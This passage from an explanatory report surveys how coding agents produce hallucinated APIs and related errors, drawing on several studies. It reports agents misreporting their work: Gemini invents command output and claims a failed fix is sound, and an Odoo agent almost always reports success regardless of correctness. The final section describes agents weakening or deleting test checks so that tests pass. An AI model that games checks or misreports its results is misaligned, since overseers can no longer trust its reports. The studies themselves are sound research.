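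The wording of the instruction can also matter. When Vercel told an agent that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and then paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the web page correctly but missed a required change to the configuration file. When told to explore the project before opening the skill, it got both right. Vercel considered this sensitivity to wording a reason not to rely on such instructions.

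An instruction that has nothing to do with reading can also affect the code. In April, Anthropic reversed an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude also did fewer lookups under this limit.

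Agents may check more when asked to find faults than when asked for approval. In another condition, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch was correct. The agents took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, at roughly twice the cost. They gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of the failed patches, down from 72%.

In one case, the patch added a field to a list in the book catalogue Open Library. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because it looked consistent with the surrounding code. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the field into `get_doc`, found that this function would leave it out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Every name in it may have been real, but the same kind of search would reveal a call to a function that doesn't exist.

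The benefit varied between models. With Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, although neither difference was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches alike, so they were no better at distinguishing between the two.

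## What errors does exploration add or leave in place?

An agent can still get an API wrong after looking it up. The lookup may return incomplete output, or the model may read the correct definition and write something else. Exploration also adds chances for error, because the agent has to name files and commands before it can read or run them, and it may get those names wrong.

### A file with its middle missing

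In 2025, Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, described an agent that invented part of a codebase after seeing only part of a file. The company ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench with only a shell, and programmers reviewed the failed runs. The agent's task was to fix a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Astropy ignored the requested number format when saving a table as HTML. The correct fix adds two lines to `html.py`.

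Gemini found that file and printed it with `cat`. The file was too long, so Gemini received only the beginning and the end, with a warning that the middle was missing. The visible part included some of the relevant code, but not the names of the class and method that contained it.

Gemini made its first error in its next message, where it said that the HTML class inherited from `core.BaseWriter`, which doesn't exist. It hadn't seen the HTML class or its `write` method either, but it named both correctly, probably because it had seen astropy in training. Nothing in its context distinguished the correct guesses from the wrong one.

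Gemini then gave the invented class a method, `_get_col_str_iters`, and wrote out the method's code as if it had read it in `core.py`. It had tried to print that file too, but the output left out all the relevant code. Its proposed fix called `self.data.get_str_vals(col)`, which failed with a `TypeError` because `get_str_vals` is real but doesn't accept that argument.

By the definition used here, the extra argument is a hallucinated API. `BaseWriter` does not count as one in the excerpts that Surge AI published, because it appears only in the model's reasoning, not in the code. A static check could have caught the extra argument, but not the mistaken reasoning that led to it.

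Gemini also wrote shell commands and their supposed output inside its reasoning, without running them. The invented output put the line it was trying to change at 365, then 364, then 362, but the line was at 440. Gemini corrected the line number after seeing real error messages, but it kept its mistaken account of how the code worked. It gave up after 39 turns and 693 modified lines, still claiming that its fix was logically sound.

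Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar mistake at first, assuming inheritance relationships that didn't exist. When its code failed, it went back to the source and found the right fix. GPT-5 noticed that part of the file was missing, read it, and fixed the bug on its first attempt.

This is a single task that Surge AI chose for the contrast between the models, and the company doesn't say how often runs went wrong in this way. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in failures that better training data might prevent. All three models have since had several successors. Still, the case shows that an agent can keep building on a guess even when it has a file reader and execution feedback. A single-pass model with the same partial file might have made the same guess, but it wouldn't have had 39 turns to build on it.

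### How agents respond when output is cut

Agents sometimes see only part of a tool's output because the scaffold cuts it. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, analysed 600 recorded runs by open-weight models in two scaffolds. Only 0.92% of the 56,164 tool outputs had a marker showing such a cut, but 367 of the runs had at least one marked output.

In 468 cases, the scaffold also suggested what to do, such as searching for something more specific, and the agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time. In the other 50 cases, the scaffold gave only a marker, and the agent narrowed the query 44.0% of the time. This was not a controlled experiment, and the two groups may have involved different kinds of output. Kumar and Pandey couldn't tell whether the agents later found the missing code. Their collection excludes runs that reached the step limit, so it probably leaves out some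 of the worst cases.

The tool an agent uses affects which part of a file it misses. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes an agent whose file reader shows up to 2,000 lines and lets the agent continue from there. The agent's shell tool keeps only the first and last 10,000 characters of very long output, so an agent that printed a long file through the shell could end up with the same kind of gap as Gemini.

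### Files and modules that don't exist

A single-pass model never has to say which file it wants to open. An agent does, and it may name a file that doesn't exist. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, call this kind of error "hallucinated tool use". They start from the assumptions behind each action, for example that a file exists or that a module defines a certain class. If *φ*(*a*) is the set of assumptions behind action *a*, and *s* is the state of the workspace just before it, the false assumptions are

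*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* in *φ*(*a*) : *p* is false in *s*}.

An action counts as hallucinated if this set contains anything.

Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 SWE-agent trajectories and confirmed 9,595 such calls, about 8% of all tool calls. At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. The table shows what the agents wrongly assumed and whether each error could be a hallucinated API.

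| False assumption | Share of invalid calls, % | Could it be a hallucinated API? |
|---|---|---|
| A file or directory exists | 43.3 | No |
| Python can import a module or package | 24.5 | Yes |
| A module or object has a certain name | 17.5 | Yes |
| A scaffold tool accepts certain arguments | 12.7 | No |
| The editor has a file open, or the file has a certain line | 2.0 | No |

One agent entered `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool interpreted `100` as a file name. The agent misused a scaffold command, which is different from hallucinating an API in the code. An example of a hallucinated API is `from dvc import DVC`, because the package `dvc` exists but doesn't define `DVC`.

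Even the errors involving modules and names, about 42% of the total, do not necessarily affect the finished code. Some occur in temporary scripts that the agent writes to reproduce a bug. Others may occur because a real package isn't installed, which the agent could fix by installing it.

The errors about files and tools arise only because the agent works in a loop. They usually show up immediately, because the scaffold rejects the command or the shell reports an error. But Shan and colleagues looked for invalid calls among actions that had failed, so their count leaves out any that went unnoticed. For example, a `grep` for a misspelled function name returns no matches and may look like a successful search.

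Recovery often took several steps. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 cases in which they could identify what the agent had been trying to reach. In 30.3% of them, the agent never successfully retried the action, and the run went on for a median of 18 more steps before failing. In the rest, the agent took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to reach a valid version. The unsuccessful runs may have failed for other reasons, because a model struggling with a task is also more likely to name things wrongly.

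These rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. The trajectories come from a collection published in 2024, and about four in five of those sampled were failures. In a later test with Qwen3.8, the researchers' detector found an error it could act on in 79 of 475 runs, or about 17%. The detector misses some errors, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Catching the error before the command runs

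That detector, StateMirror, reads each command and any Python script it would run, then checks the agent's assumptions against the workspace without executing anything. The researchers tested it on 2,508 labelled actions from four agents. Of the actions it flagged, 94.0% were invalid, and it found 72.2% of all the invalid actions. A linter that checked for undefined names but didn't follow imports found only 35 of the 1,401 invalid actions. This supports the earlier point that SWE-agent's linter would miss most hallucinated APIs.

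Agents usually corrected an invalid call when StateMirror reported exactly what was missing. In a test of 100 calls, they fixed 95, although seven of the replacements contained a new error. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with another that the package didn't define either. The warnings were specific and came before the command ran, so the 95% rate may not apply to ordinary error messages.

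Shan and colleagues also replayed the 79 Qwen3.8 runs from the first detected error, this time blocking invalid calls. This reduced the agent's time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. The errors in these runs therefore mainly wasted time and tokens, although 79 runs may be too few to detect a modest effect on success.

### When a failed check looks like a pass

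An agent's own command can hide an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this with outdated project instructions. One project's `AGENTS.md` gave the test command as `pytest tests/ifds`, but the developers had moved the tests to another directory. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs.

The command found no tests, but the agents often passed its output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines, and the shell then reported that the whole command had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

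The agents generally noticed and found the right tests within a few steps, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the instruction file. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured task success and tool calls rather than invented names, but a check that runs no tests can't reveal a hallucinated API. In the running example, an agent that trusted the reported success could leave `settings.load_config(path)` in `server.py`.

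### New documentation, old call

A model can also have the right documentation in its context and still write the call it learned in training. In their study of 270 library changes, Ashik and colleagues measured how often older models did this. They first counted the answers that made at least some use of the change described in the prompt, then ran those answers with the correct version of the library.

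| Information in the prompt | Answers that used the change, % | Of those, answers that ran, % |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 74.64 | 42.55 |
| Description and full documentation | 92.87 | 66.36 |

Multiplying the two columns shows that about 62% of answers both used the change and ran when the model had the documentation, compared with about 32% when it had only the description.

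Ashik and colleagues also classified the failures that remained after they told the models to reason step by step and check their code against the documentation. Of 2,970 answers, 195 didn't use the API change. Only about 32 of these, or 1% of all answers, used just the old API, and about 24 more mixed old and new calls. In about 82 cases, the model ignored what the documentation required.

That last group can also include older functions. GPT-4o mini, for example, had documentation for the new NumPy function `unique_values` but called the older `np.unique`. That function still exists, so this is not a hallucinated API.

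Wrong parameters were a more common problem. Another 781 answers used the change but failed to run, about 208 of them because of incorrect arguments. Some of these included a parameter that didn't exist, while others left out a required one. In another failure, GPT-4o mini gave SciPy's `cubature` function an unsupported value for `rule`. A check of API names would have missed this error because the parameter was real and only its value was invented.

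Judging by the study's adoption rates, models failed to use a newly added function in only about 19 of more than 1,000 answers. They invented a function in 63% of those failures, or about 12.

These results come from models that were given the documentation in a prompt, not from agents that found it themselves. Running the code would show an agent many of the remaining errors, but not its use of old functions that still work.

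Agents can also read the current code and still follow older instructions, much as the models Weng and colleagues tested copied outdated signatures. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code and Codex CLI on 40 projects. In one example, the instruction file still had a rule to use `print` for progress messages after the project had switched to logging. Claude Code typically used `print` anyway and pointed out the conflict in its final reply.

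*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* attributes this to the scaffold, which gives the model the file as an instruction but the code only as tool output. When the researchers added a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence, the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices. `print` is a real function, so following the old instruction didn't produce a hallucinated API. It could have if the instruction had named a project function that someone had since renamed.

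### Inventions that raise no exception

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested an agent on Odoo, business software that records a company's sales, stock and employees. The agent had a shell, access to the database and a few examples of how Odoo organises its data, but no full documentation. They ran it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 tasks and checked whether the final records were correct, but did not count hallucinated APIs.

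Bad imports and wrong field names raised exceptions, so the agent found out about them immediately. Even so, GPT-5 scored lower because it had more trouble making correct API calls.

A different kind of invention, a made-up rule about storage, went unnoticed. The agent had to remove circuit boards with condensation damage from the company's stock. It decided that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, but they were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. It searched for a storage location called "fridge", found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

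The search ran correctly. "Fridge" was an invented data value, not a function or field, so this was not a hallucinated API. The agent also misread the empty result, which showed that the location didn't exist but gave no information about the boards.

In another task, the agent had to buy only from American suppliers. Odoo stored each supplier's country, but instead of checking that field, the agent looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name. Again, the code ran without an error. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. This was a small case study, and Ivanov and colleagues don't say how often each kind of error occurred.

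An invented API name can also go unnoticed if the web service ignores it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored at least one of them and returned the count for all records as if the request had succeeded. The largest count was 691 times too high. If an agent made up such a filter, running the code would not reveal the hallucinated API, because the code would raise no exception.

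In their main experiments, Dip and colleagues changed one filter name in the documentation for nine real databases. The agents then gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, using names from the documentation rather than making them up. Checking each request against the service's published list of parameters reduced this to 21.0%.

Newer models had similar trouble on a separate benchmark with faults built into the server. Three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 70.2% of the runs with a fault. The task was difficult because the service returned only a number, with no records for the agent to inspect. Among seven open models, warning the agent about a suspicious result lowered the share of wrong answers only slightly, from 74.0% to 70.1%. Adding the option to answer that the count could not be determined lowered the share to 18.2%.

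### Removing the check instead of fixing the code

An agent can also hide an error by deleting the line that reveals it. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared tests written by a DeepSeek model on its own with tests written by three coding agents using DeepSeek. The tests used mocks, stand-ins for real objects. A programmer sets what a mock returns and can then check whether the code called it correctly.

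Reviewers examined 660 sets of tests that ran. When the model worked alone, about 70% of the faults they found were mistakes in how the mocks behaved, such as returning the wrong value. With the agents, most faults were in the checks on how the code used the mocks (66.67% in Java and 81.54% in Python). Missing checks alone made up more than 44% of the agents' faults in each language. *Executable but Unfaithful* explains that agents often got a test to run by weakening or removing a strict check.

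These percentages are shares of the faults, so they don't show that agents left out more checks overall than the model did alone. Both kinds of fault can occur without an invented name. But if an agent deletes a failing line that calls a nonexistent method, the final code contains one fewer hallucinated API and the test checks less. Researchers comparing hallucination rates would count that as an improvement unless they also looked at what the agent had removed.
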